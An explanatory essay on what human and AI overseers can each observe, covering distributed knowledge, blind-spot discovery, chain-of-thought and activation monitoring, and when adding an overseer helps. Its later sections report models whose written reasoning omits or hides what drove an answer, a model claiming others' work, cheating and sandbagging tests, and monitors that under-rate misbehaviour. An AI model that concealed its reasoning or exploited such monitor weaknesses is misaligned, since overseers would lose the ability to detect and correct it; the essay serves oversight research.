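# Complementary sensing in AI oversight: what human and AI overseers can each observe, and when the difference helps

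## What does it mean for two overseers to observe different things?

Oversight of an AI system means that a person or another AI system, the *overseer*, watches its work and can judge, correct or stop it. The system being watched is the *agent*, such as a program that recommends drugs, a robot that fetches goods from shelves, or a language model that edits software. Some overseers help because they reason better than the agent about the same facts. Others help because they have facts that the agent lacks, from another sensor, another set of records, or being in the room. Complementary sensing means that each party receives information that the other does not.

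The *state* is everything about the situation that bears on whether an action is good, which can include people's wishes as well as physical facts. An *observation* is what one party receives about the state, through sensors, records or any other channel. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose depth cameras and force sensors detect a half-collapsed shelf bracket. The floor operator cannot see the bracket, but only she knows how she weighs safety against speed. Whether the robot should grab the top item depends on both facts. Each party has *private information*, meaning information about the state that the other lacks.

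### States that an observer cannot tell apart

Take a hospital case with invented numbers. An AI agent can tell from a patient's record whether the patient already takes something that interacts badly with a new drug. The probability of such an interaction is 0.2. A nurse at the bedside can see whether the patient has a rash, which has probability 0.1 and is independent of the interaction. The record contains no information about a rash, and the nurse has not read the record. Giving the drug is worth +10 if neither problem is present and −40 otherwise. Withholding it is worth 0.

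| State | Probability | Agent observes | Nurse observes | Worth of giving the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.72 | no interaction | no rash | +10 |
| Rash only | 0.08 | no interaction | rash | −40 |
| Interaction only | 0.18 | interaction | no rash | −40 |
| Both problems | 0.02 | interaction | rash | −40 |

An observation function assigns to each state the observation that a party receives in it. States that give a party the same observation are *indistinguishable* to that party, so the function sorts the states into groups. The agent's function puts "neither problem" and "rash only" in one group, and "interaction only" and "both problems" in another. The nurse's function groups "neither problem" with "interaction only", and "rash only" with "both problems".

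Logicians use these groups to define knowledge. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) sets out the standard model, in which a party knows a statement if it is true in every state that the party cannot tell apart from the actual one. A nurse who sees a rash therefore knows that the drug is a bad idea, because it is a bad idea in both states in her group. A nurse who sees no rash does not know that the drug is safe, because her group includes "interaction only".

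The same definition works for machines, without implying that they are aware of anything. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, applied it to processors in a computer network and left open whether a processor's view is its complete history or only its present internal state. If the view is only the present state, a processor can forget, because it can no longer tell apart two different histories that lead to the same state. In that case, a record that an agent once read but no longer holds in memory does not help it tell one state from another.

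Sensors and people also make mistakes. A nurse, for example, can miss a faint rash. An observation therefore seldom rules out a state, but it makes some states more probable than others. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) covers this case by defining a joint probability distribution, for each state, over what the human and the AI observe. The distribution has to be joint because their errors may be correlated.

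### Pooling

Suppose the patient has neither problem. The agent finds no interaction, which leaves "neither problem" and "rash only". The nurse finds no rash, which leaves "neither problem" and "interaction only". Only "neither problem" is on both lists, so the pair can identify the patient's state, although neither the agent nor the nurse could do so alone. In Halpern and Moses's paper, the general rule is that the states a group cannot tell apart from the actual one are the intersection of its members' sets, so the group can tell two states apart if at least one member can. Halpern and Moses call what a group knows in this sense *distributed knowledge*.

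In the hospital case, either party can discover alone that the drug is dangerous, but they must pool their observations to establish that it is safe.

Pooling does not always pin the state down. In an example from *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, two mothers each have a daughter who is either at the playground or at the library. Each girl has promised to phone her own mother if she finds herself at the playground without the other girl. Neither phone rings. Each mother can rule out one of the four possibilities, namely that her own daughter is alone at the playground. If the mothers talk, they can rule out both of the cases in which the girls are apart, and so they learn that the girls are together. They still don't know where. (The silence of each phone is itself an observation here, which is easy to overlook.)

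Distributed knowledge is also only what someone with both views would know, and there may be no such person. Somebody has to pass the observation on, which is easier when the parties know who can see what. In an example from the same textbook, Alice and Bob are each travelling to an interview. Alice cannot tell whether Bob will be late, but she knows that he can, so she knows whom to ask. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) notes from earlier field research that people who work with AI tools are often unaware of exactly which information only they have. A nurse may not mention the rash, for example, because she assumes it is already in the record.

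### Redundant observations

Two parties can receive different inputs without having different information in any useful sense. Suppose the agent cannot access the patient's record and reads only the note that the nurse types after her visit, with the occasional typing error. The nurse looks at the patient's skin and the agent reads the note, but everything the note conveys about the patient comes from what the nurse saw, so she would learn nothing about the patient by reading it back.

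Garber and colleagues give the exact condition. Write $S$ for the state, $O^H$ for the human's observation and $O^A$ for the AI's. The AI has *redundant observations* if

$$O^A \perp S \mid O^H,$$

that is, if $O^A$ is independent of the state once one knows $O^H$. Equivalently, the state influences $O^A$ only by way of $O^H$, as it influences the typed note only by way of what the nurse saw. Swapping the letters gives the condition for the human's observations to be redundant. The condition can hold in one direction and fail in the other: the note is redundant to someone who has the nurse's view, but her view is not redundant to someone who has only an error-prone note. When one party's observations are redundant, the other party can make the decision alone without loss, as the same paper proves for its model.

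Two views are complementary in information when neither is redundant. In the hospital case, knowing about the rash leaves the chance of an interaction at 0.2, and knowing about the interaction leaves the chance of a rash at 0.1, so each observation adds information the other doesn't provide. Garber and colleagues' leading example has the same structure. A person knows which version of an operating system is running, an AI assistant knows which version a piece of file-deleting code suits, and whether to run the code depends on both facts.

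Two overseers can observe the same subject without being redundant. For example, if two thermometers in the same room each have their own random error, the second reading still adds information about the temperature after the first.

### What the second view is worth

A non-redundant observation adds information about the state, but that information may not improve any decision. Finding out whether it does requires working out the best action under each arrangement, and the hospital case is small enough to do this in full.

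With no observation, the only options are to give the drug to every such patient or to none. Giving it is worth 0.72 × 10 − 0.28 × 40 = −4.0 on average, so the best policy is to withhold it, which has an expected value of 0.

With only the nurse's view, the best choice when there is a rash is to withhold the drug. When there is no rash, the chance of an interaction is still 0.2, so giving the drug has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, the same as withholding it. The nurse's observations therefore don't improve on always withholding the drug, and the expected value stays at 0.

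With the agent's view alone, the best choice is to withhold the drug if there is an interaction and give it otherwise. The probability of no interaction is 0.8. In that case the rash is the only remaining risk, and giving the drug is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. The expected value is 0.8 × 5 = 4.0.

With both views, the patient gets the drug only when neither problem is present, and the expected value is 0.72 × 10 = 7.2.

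| Views available | When the patient gets the drug | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | 0 |
| Nurse's | never (or, equally good, when there is no rash) | 0 |
| Agent's | when there is no interaction | 4.0 |
| Both | when there is neither | 7.2 |

So the nurse's view is worth nothing alone and 3.2 when added to the agent's. The 3.2 comes from one row of the first table, the 8 per cent of cases in which the patient has a rash and no interaction. The agent acting alone would give the drug and lose 40, and the nurse prevents this (0.08 × 40 = 3.2). Without the agent, the interactions she cannot see make giving the drug worse on average than withholding it, even for patients with clear skin, so her observation would not change the decision.

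The zero is mostly not an artefact of setting the harm at −40, which is exactly the break-even point. If the harm were −50, the nurse's view would still be worth nothing alone, and it would add 4.0 to the agent's. At −30, it would be worth 1.8 alone and add 2.4 to the agent's. Scoring each overseer in isolation would undervalue the nurse's view in all three versions, and in two of them would give it no value at all.

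The 7.2 also depends on a sensible rule for combining the views. If the hospital gave the drug whenever *at least one* of the two raised no objection, only patients with both problems would not receive it, and the expected value would be 0.72 × 10 − 0.26 × 40 = −3.2. That is worse than ignoring both of them. It therefore helps to reserve the word *complementarity* for cases where the two parties combined do better than the better of them alone, as Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022) do in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*. With the same observations, the nurse and the agent achieve complementarity under the cautious rule (7.2 against 4.0) but not under the permissive one.

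### Different information or different processing

Now suppose the overseer is a second AI system that reads only the agent's transcript. The agent already had all of this information, so the overseer's observations are redundant. The overseer may still catch mistakes, but only by processing the same information differently.

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases by dividing any decision into input, processing and output. In *information asymmetry*, the parties receive different observations. In *capability asymmetry*, they receive the same observations but process them differently. The researchers designed an experiment for each.

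The researchers used house prices to study information asymmetry. An AI model estimated prices from a table of facts (street, city, bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area). The human participants saw the same table, and some also saw a photograph of the house, which the researchers had withheld from the model. Before they saw the model's estimate, participants with only the table were off by $251,282 on average, and those who also had the photograph were off by $200,510. The photograph evidently contained information about the price that the table did not.

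In one example of capability asymmetry, people and an AI classifier sorted the same distorted pictures into categories such as airplane, dog and car. The researchers then trained a second classifier partly on people's answers, to make it better at the pictures people find hard. Each classifier got 4 of the 15 test pictures wrong. But the share of pictures that the AI got wrong and the person got right rose from 6.4 per cent with the original classifier to 24.8 per cent with the new one, although neither the people nor the AI had been given anything new to observe. The increase was partly due to the study's design, since the researchers also considered the classifiers' non-overlapping errors when they picked the 15 pictures.

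A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine giving one party all of the other's inputs. The house-price model could in principle receive the photograph, which would remove the difference in information, though whether it could use the photograph well is a question of capability. In the case of the distorted pictures, both parties already have the same inputs.

Past experience is harder to classify. Rastogi and colleagues list it among the inputs, whereas Hemmer and colleagues discuss it under capability. It seems cleaner to count as information only what an overseer receives about the current case. What the nurse learned about rashes from a hundred earlier patients is then part of how she processes the information about this one.

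Two overseers can have access to the same material but differ in how much of it they can process or understand. In another of Tong's illustrations, a coding agent finds a latent timing bug in a company's login software, and its supervisor is a chief executive with no technical training. Tong models the bug as the agent's private information, yet the executive may well be able to open every file the agent opened. She just can't understand the code. Garber and colleagues similarly list both faster computation and more sensors as reasons an AI might observe more than a person. Grouping differences in access with differences in ability does little harm in a mathematical model, where only the facts each party can act on matter, but the distinction is important to anyone trying to close the gap. The agent in the nurse example only needs to be sent the nurse's finding, whereas the executive would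 need a one-sentence explanation of the bug in plain language, from a source she has reason to trust.

The formal definition of knowledge depends only on what information a party has. Halpern and Moses point out that it ignores computing power, so a party counts as knowing whatever follows from its view, even if it could never work it out. By that definition, an executive with the files on her laptop already knows about the bug.

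## What can people perceive that an AI cannot, and what can an AI perceive that people cannot?

Most of what people can perceive and AI systems cannot is information that nobody has turned into data. An agent that reads only the patient's record, for example, cannot see a rash, however much computing power it has. What AI systems can perceive and people cannot is more often information that people have but can't make sense of, as when an executive has the code on her laptop but can't understand it. The main exceptions are an agent's written reasoning and internal calculations, which an overseer sees only if somebody provides access.

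### What people can observe

A person in the room can see, hear and smell things that no sensor there records. She has this advantage because of where she is, not because she is human. For example, a nurse at a patient's bedside can see a rash that an AI agent without a camera cannot. A camera above the bed would show the agent the rash, and the nurse would no longer see it if she worked from home.

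Laboratory work gives some idea of how much of people's advantage remains once someone has written the observation down. In April 2026, OpenAI tested its GPT-5.5 model as part of its checks on biological risk. Each of the 108 questions in one test described a published lab protocol with a serious error added, reported the result of following it, and asked for a fix. The consensus score of 19 PhD scientists was 54 per cent, and every model in the comparison scored lower. Another test used multiple-choice questions meant to be answerable only by people with hands-on experience or the right contacts in the field. The experts' consensus score was 80 per cent. Leaving refusals aside, GPT-5.5 scored lower than that, but a stronger version, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 81.67 per cent.

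In both tests, the question contained everything there was to observe, so the scores compare how well people and models use an observation. On one of the two tests, the best model had caught up with the experts. A person at the bench, or a camera if there is one, still has to detect that a flask has gone cloudy.

People also have access to conversations that an AI overseer may not see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, gives a small example. A second AI model monitored Astra's written reasoning to judge whether Astra had obtained confirmation before taking certain actions. Some of the monitor's apparent mistakes arose because Astra relied on the user's approval in a later message that the monitor could not see. That approval was recorded, but if a manager approves a deletion in person, an overseer who works only from logs cannot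 tell whether it was authorised.

Institutional facts are similar. A member of staff may know that the colleague who signed a request left the company last week, or that the "temporary" folder holds the only copy of the accounts. Either fact would take a minute to write down, but nobody has had a reason to. Holstein and colleagues' work suggests that people who know such things often don't realise that the AI system lacks this information.

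### People as the source of their own preferences

The state also includes what people want. A new camera can give an agent the nurse's view, but no equipment can make anyone other than the patient the source of what the patient wants. Something is a human value only if people hold it, so it makes little sense to say that an action accords with human values if nobody would endorse it even after careful thought and with good information.

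One objection is that a person who is the source of a fact may still report it badly. People answer in a hurry, contradict themselves, and give different answers when someone rephrases the question. An AI system with a record of ten years of a person's choices might predict what she will be glad of next month better than she can. The objection extends to a committee that reviews an AI system's proposals. The committee is a physical system, so a good enough predictor could work out its verdict without convening it, which would also prevent anyone from flattering or misleading its members.

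People can reduce some of this inconsistency by deliberating, taking more time, or using AI help to find contradictions in what they have said. It is less clear whether such procedures can or should remove all of it, since some snap judgements may express what people really care about. But a prediction of the committee's verdict is correct only if it matches what the committee would have decided, and the only direct way to check is to ask the committee. Asking matters most when people's wishes have changed or the situation has no precedent, which is also when old records are least useful.

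The point about definition shows that people have to be consulted somewhere in the process, but not that a particular answer someone gives should override an AI system's prediction. A person's answer and past choices are both imperfect evidence of what she wants, and each can contain information that the other lacks.

### Finding the cases where an agent lacks a feature

When a person can observe something that the agent has no input for, the agent's data may not reveal the gap. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for finding such gaps from an overseer's feedback. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, often in a simulator because mistakes there do little harm.

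One example is a car that learns to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car represents a street the same way whether or not an ambulance is there, even though it should pull over for the ambulance and otherwise keep driving. More practice in the simulator won't help, because the simulator has no ambulances to learn from.

Write $s$ for a state as the agent represents it, $r$ for a real state, and $\pi(s)$ for the action the agent has learned to take in $s$. Let $A(r,a)=1$ if action $a$ is unacceptable in $r$, and 0 if it is acceptable. Then $s$ is a *blind spot* if

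$$\text{there is a real state } r \text{ that the agent represents as } s, \text{ with } A(r,\pi(s))=1.$$

One bad case is enough. The street is a blind spot even if there is almost never an ambulance on it.

The overseer observes $r$, but the agent can only associate the feedback with $s$. If the agent keeps driving down the street on three days and there is an ambulance on the third, it receives the labels "acceptable", "acceptable" and "unacceptable" for what looks to it like the same state. The labels conflict only for the agent, because the overseer can see the ambulance. One "unacceptable" label proves that the state is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels proves that it is safe. Suppose there is an ambulance 5 per cent of the time; the probability that twenty independent observations are all labelled "acceptable" is then $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent.

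How the overseer gives feedback matters too. With *corrections*, the agent acts and the overseer stops it when it does something unacceptable. With *demonstrations*, the overseer performs the task and the agent compares the overseer's actions with what it would have done. Their choices can differ and both be acceptable, as braking and changing lanes might be. Demonstrations can therefore produce false alarms, unless the overseer later says which of the agent's different choices would have been acceptable.

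Ramakrishnan and colleagues turn these labels into a rule for asking in several steps:

1. A statistical procedure estimates which visited states are blind spots. It starts from the average label for each state, estimates how often safe states and blind spots produce each label, uses that to revise its guess about each state, and repeats until the guesses settle.
2. A classifier learns from these estimates to predict blind spots among states that the agent has not visited. Because blind spots are rare, the researchers give them extra weight in training and then adjust the cutoff, so that the classifier flags about the right share of states.
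3. When the agent reaches a state that the classifier flags, it asks the overseer what to do. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

The classifier can only use features the agent has, so it can generalise only if blind spots correlate with those features. For example, an agent with no feature for "ambulance" may still detect that a vehicle is unusually large.

#### The two games

The researchers tested the method in two simple video games, each with a training version and a changed version that represented the real world. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the changed version, some of the fruit on the right-hand side is bad, and the agent loses 100 points when it is directly under a bad fruit. The agent cannot observe which fruit is bad, but it can observe which side the fruit is on, so the game satisfies the assumption about correlated features by design.

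In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes and has learned to fly high and swoop down. The changed version has steel pipes, where this still works, and copper pipes, where the agent loses 100 points for flying high. The agent cannot observe which material a pipe is made of.

The overseer in both games was a program trained on the full state, not a person. A strict version accepted only the best action, and a lenient version rejected only actions much worse than the best one.

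Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of feedback. The classifier's F1 score combines how many blind spots it finds with how many of its alarms are right, and 1 is perfect. In Catcher with the strict overseer, feedback on randomly chosen states gave scores above 0.99, but no real overseer would comment on random moments. Corrections and demonstrations, which follow the course of a game, gave scores between 0.45 and 0.49. With the lenient overseer, corrections reached 0.52 on unvisited states, and demonstrations only 0.15 or 0.27, depending on whether the overseer reviewed the differences afterwards.

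Demonstrations did badly because the demonstrator was good at the game. The demonstrator moved away from bad fruit early, so the agent never received feedback about being close to it, even though the agent's own policy would take it there. With corrections, the agent approached the bad fruit and the overseer stopped it there. An expert who can see a danger may therefore teach an agent little about it if she only shows what she would do.

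The FlappyBird results show what this meant when the agent used the classifier to decide when to ask:

| How the agent decides when to ask | Reward (strict) | Share of time it asks | Reward (lenient) | Share of time it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Learned from demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Learned from demonstrations with review | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
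| Learned from corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |

With the lenient overseer, the agent that had learned from corrections asked 14 per cent of the time and closed 58 per cent of the gap between never asking and always asking. The agent that had learned from reviewed demonstrations did worse than if it had never asked. In the review, the overseer had approved the agent's choices in early states where they did no harm yet, so the agent didn't ask there and ended up flying high. Without the review, the agent earned more, although it was overcautious because it treated every difference as a warning.

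None of the learned rules performed nearly as well as always asking, which suggests that many serious mistakes remained. Some of this gap comes from the classifier's settings, which treated an unnecessary question as being as bad as a missed danger. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that a lower threshold would increase both the reward and the number of questions. The larger uncertainty is whether people would give feedback as consistently as the program did.

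A machine with different sensors can also be the overseer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detects shape but not colour, while an ordinary camera detects colour but not three-dimensional shape, so each could expose the other's blind spots.

Some gaps are easier to find because the agent can observe that something is blocking its view. *Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue* (2026) describes cars that use AI models to judge which objects block their view, rate each hidden area as a high, medium or low concern, and message another vehicle that can see behind the obstacle. In one case, a car was turning left, and an oncoming car waiting to turn left hid part of the road. Another vehicle confirmed that the hidden area was empty, and the first car completed its turn. A car that can detect the obstacle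 can work out what to ask and whom, but the agent that has no feature for ambulances has no such cue and needs an overseer's feedback to learn that there is anything to ask about.

### Volume and patterns across many runs

AI systems can take in sensor data that people have no sense for, such as the depth and force readings in Tong's warehouse. More often, their advantage is the volume of data they can take in. A language model can read every line of a long log, and many copies can read many logs at once.

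OpenAI used an AI monitor to compare GPT-5.5 with the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking. It took recorded internal coding sessions, restarted them partway through in a simulated environment, and let each model continue. The monitor then rated the final turn for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Each model reached severity 3 in 0.01 per cent of cases, so a person reading at random would have to read about 10,000 sessions, on average, to find one. GPT-5.5 also showed more of certain minor faults, such as acting as though existing work was its own, but even a careful reader can't see a difference in rates from a single session.

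OpenAI's staff could open any of these sessions and see everything the monitor sees, but at the time its reviewers mainly read transcripts from internal use that the monitor had rated 3 or 4. On 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had rated 3, the monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6 per cent of attempts. That is a small set, and the monitor's instructions already described the kinds of misbehaviour involved. When the researchers removed the relevant description to simulate unanticipated misbehaviour, the monitor still rated 95 per cent of the severity-3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. It would therefore flag most new problems, but often rate them just below the level that people usually review. OpenAI said it was developing further stages to move unusual low-rated cases up the queue.

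The human advantages described above depend on which transcripts reach a reviewer. She may know that nobody authorised a deletion, for example, but she can use that knowledge only if she sees the transcript.

### What the agent's written reasoning adds

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. An overseer who can read these steps may be able to distinguish cases that look the same from the output alone. For example, if a medical question includes a patient's guess about his own illness and the model gives the same answer, it may have relied on the guess or reached the answer independently. The written reasoning may differ between these two cases.

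In the notation of information theory, let $Y$ be the fact the overseer wants to establish (here, whether the guess influenced the answer), $A$ the agent's visible actions and $R$ its written reasoning. The value

$$I(Y;R\mid A)$$

is the *conditional mutual information*, the amount that the reasoning tells the overseer about $Y$ beyond what the actions already do. It is zero exactly when the reasoning is redundant for this purpose, and it is never negative. An ideal monitor can therefore only gain from reading the reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses a quantity of this kind to derive how much information a monitor needs, at a minimum, to reach a given accuracy.

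Real monitors can do worse than the ideal because they can misinterpret extra text. In rare cases in one of the GPT-5.5 tests, the monitor mistook a particular answer that the reasoning mentioned as a possibility for the model's chosen answer, even where the reasoning seemed to reject it.

To measure the gain in practice, OpenAI has an agent do a task and then asks a second model a question about what the agent did. The monitor receives only the reasoning, only the actions and final answer, or everything. The tests come in three forms:

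- *Intervention* tests add something such as a hint and ask whether it influenced the answer.
- *Process* tests ask which steps the agent took, for example which theorem it used in a proof.
- *Outcome* tests ask about a property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

The score depends on both the share of true cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything.

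The system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both report that monitors did substantially better when they saw the model's reasoning, or everything, than when they saw only its actions. Longer reasoning generally helped. The company that builds the models also designed and ran these tests, but there is some evidence from elsewhere. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested openly available models and also found much lower scores for action-only monitors. In several examples from one small model, the reasoning openly linked the answer to a hint, but the final answer left that link out. The researchers had asked for a brief explanation, and they don't interpret the omission as deliberate concealment.

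Measurement in this area is also easy to get wrong. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in OpenAI's earlier method for intervention tests. The researchers run each problem 30 times without a hint and 30 times with it, and check whether the model gives the hinted answer more often. They used to keep every problem that showed any rise. But when a hint has no effect, chance produces a rise about half the time. In one test of whether models deliberately underperform, this made the reasoning seem to become less informative during training when it had not. The new method uses 60 per cent of the runs to decide whether to keep a problem and the rest to calculate the score.

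### How an overseer can lose the written reasoning

Guan and colleagues distinguish between written reasoning that lacks the relevant information and written reasoning that contains it in a form the monitor cannot understand. The first is a problem of information and the second a problem of capability, so a better monitor can help only with the second. The reasoning doesn't have to contain everything, though. If an agent multiplying long numbers skips the step "2 × 2 = 4", a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow.

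*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out a longer list of conditions. The model has to write out its reasoning, and need to do so for complex tasks. The text has to be readable and reflect the computation that produced the answer, and the monitor has to use it to catch harmful behaviour. Reading the reasoning also has to work better than watching actions alone, since otherwise there is little reason to preserve it.

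Readability is the easiest of these to check. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether a person could follow a model's chain of thought, and treats the result as a lower bound on what monitors in general could use. An AI monitor might understand compressed or odd language that a person can't.

It is harder to tell whether the text reflects the real computation, because it can fail to in several ways. The model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. Writing may help the model compute while the words reveal little about how. Or the exact wording may carry a hidden code. Davies and Bearman match each possibility with a test. Researchers can add a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They can alter or delete the reasoning and see whether performance falls as expected. They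 can also paraphrase it, because a model that relied on a hidden code would do worse when the wording changed.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning (*Safety overview*, 2026). The system card attributes most of the decline in ordinary conditions to length. Astra's reasoning is shorter, more often empty or nearly so, and more likely to leave out the evidence that a monitor needs. When the researchers compared longer passages of similar length, most of the difference disappeared.

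In a few tests it didn't. In the test with the patient's own opinion, adding the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the opinion. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the added information, but monitors that saw everything still generally did worse with Astra. The noise problem that Guan and colleagues found probably doesn't explain this, because OpenAI used the corrected method for Astra.

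Other developers have reported related problems. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon model as harder to monitor than past models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. No leading developer publishes measurements for all the conditions, and the existing figures are hard to compare because methods differ.

A change in model design could further reduce the role of written reasoning. A *looped* model runs its calculation through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work before it writes anything. Media reports said that Astra uses such a design, though OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than that it would lead other companies to take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps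 at all.

Outside evaluators can't check a developer's results without the original reasoning text. Developers have some grounds for withholding it, since competitors could train on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman recommend giving it to qualified outsiders, and note that several companies have already shared it with the evaluation group METR under agreed terms. Someone also has to monitor the text. OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitoring system would probably have caught its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 if it had been running.

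### Internal activations

A model computes each word of its written reasoning from its *activations*, the numbers it produces at each layer. In principle, someone who had all the activations and could interpret them perfectly would learn nothing more from the written reasoning about how the model reached its answer.

In practice, people can't read a model's activations directly. An overseer needs software that translates patterns in the numbers into statements such as "the model is treating this as a test", and that software can be wrong. The model's written reasoning is less complete, but it is in something close to ordinary language. If the reasoning becomes less informative, activations become more important. OpenAI names activation monitoring among the methods that could supplement reading the reasoning.

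### An inventory of channels

Most advantages that human and AI overseers have over each other disappear when both get the same input. But a change in the model can deprive every overseer of the model's written reasoning at once.

| Channel | Who has it | What would remove the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sights, sounds and smells at the scene | A person who is present | A camera, microphone or other sensor connected to the agent |
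| Spoken conversations | The people who took part | A recording or note that the agent can read |
| Institutional facts, such as who may approve a request | Staff | A digital record that somebody keeps up to date |
| A person's own preferences | That person | Nothing can replace the source, but records of past choices may reduce how often an agent has to ask |
| A feature missing from the agent's representation | A person or machine with the right sensor | Adding the feature and retraining the agent |
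| The view behind an obstacle | Whoever is on the other side | A message or a shared camera feed |
| Depth, force and similar readings | The machine with the sensor | A display or alarm that a person can interpret |
| Complete logs and long documents | AI systems in practice, though people can often open them | A summary or search tool that the person has reason to trust |
| Rates and patterns across many runs | An AI monitor that processes all the runs | Published statistics, with samples from every severity level for people to check |
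| The agent's written reasoning | People and AI monitors to whom the developer gives access | Wider access would share it; empty, unreadable or misleading reasoning would end it for everyone |
| Internal activations | Whoever runs the model and has tools to interpret them | Access to the model's internals for outsiders, with the same tools |

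## When does a second view make oversight more reliable?

A second view costs time and money, and it can make decisions worse as well as better. Suppose an AI agent that tidies a company's servers proposes to delete a folder. An AI monitor checks the proposal against the logs, and the company is thinking of adding a second overseer. She will make the verdict more reliable if four conditions hold:

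1. *Her view is not redundant.* If she reads only a summary of the same logs, she receives nothing about the folder that the monitor lacks.
2. *Her view separates states that call for different actions.* She may know that the folder dates from March, which the logs leave open. If the company ought to keep the folder whatever its date, this knowledge cannot improve the decision.
3. *Her errors do not depend too much on the monitor's.* If the same misleading folder name fools both of them, her approval adds little to the monitor's.
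4. *The way of combining the two views lets hers change the verdict.* If she sees only the proposals that the monitor has flagged, she can cancel a false alarm, but she can never catch a harmful deletion that the monitor missed.

The dependence condition can be met to varying degrees, and it matters most when overseers report their verdicts without the evidence behind them.

### Comparing sources of information

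In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, state his ordering in terms of payoffs. Let $R_S(V)$ be the average payoff of someone who observes $V$ and then makes the best possible decision, where $S$ sets the payoffs. Source $V_1$ is at least as informative as $V_2$ if

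$$R_S(V_1) \ge R_S(V_2) \quad \text{for every } S.$$

Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when $V_2$ has the same statistics as a noisier copy of $V_1$, made by adding noise that does not depend on the state.

For example, a monitor might object to 90 per cent of harmful acts and 5 per cent of harmless ones. A noisy copy that reverses the monitor's verdict at random one time in ten would object to 82 per cent of harmful acts and 14 per cent of harmless ones, so nobody choosing between the two should prefer the copy.

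Most pairs of sources have no such ranking. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of harmful acts with 30 per cent false alarms is better than one that catches 60 per cent with 1 per cent false alarms if missed harm is very serious, but the second monitor is better if unnecessary stops do more damage. When the question is yes or no, such as whether an act is harmful, Guo and colleagues explain that you can check whether a ranking exists by comparing the sources only on decisions of the form "act if the probability is above this threshold", at every threshold.

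Blackwell's ordering ranks sources as replacements for each other, so an overseer who ranks lower may still be worth adding. A separate sensor might also object to 82 per cent of harmful acts and 14 per cent of harmless ones, but make errors independent of the first monitor's. When the first monitor is silent, an objection from this sensor multiplies the odds of harm by almost six (82/14). An objection from the noisy copy in the same situation shows only that the random reversal happened. Both object at the same rates, so a company could not tell from those rates alone which one was worth adding.

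### Substitutes and complements

Two sources are *substitutes* if having one makes the other less useful, and *complements* if having one makes the other more useful. Guo and colleagues illustrate the extreme case of complements with two random bits and a state that is 1 exactly when the bits differ. Knowing one bit doesn't help predict the state, but knowing both determines it. The nurse's view in the hospital case was a milder example, since it was useful only when combined with the agent's view.

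Whether two sources are substitutes or complements depends on the decision as well as the sources. Suppose two independent tests each raise an alarm in 80 per cent of harmful cases and 20 per cent of harmless ones, and the aim is to classify as many cases correctly as possible.

| Share of cases that are harmful | Accuracy with no test | With one test | With both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
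| 10% | 90% | 90% | 92.8% |

When half the cases are harmful, the second test does not improve accuracy. If it agrees with the first, the verdict stays the same, and if it disagrees, the case is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. A third test would break these ties and raise accuracy to 89.6 per cent. When harm is rarer, a single alarm leaves the probability of harm at only 31 per cent, so the best verdict after one test is "harmless" whatever the result. Two alarms raise the probability to 64 per cent, which changes the best verdict to "harmful".

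So a second view can be independent of the first and just as good, yet still fail the condition that it separate states calling for different actions. In the first row it separates them a little, but never enough to change a decision. If the overseers had another option, such as pausing the agent to investigate, their disagreement would become useful.

### How often both overseers miss

Suppose each of two overseers misses a share $p$ of harmful acts, and any objection stops the act. Harm gets through only if both miss it. If their misses were independent this would happen in $p^2$ of cases. Otherwise it depends on $\phi$, the correlation between their misses among harmful acts:

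$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \phi\,p(1-p).$$

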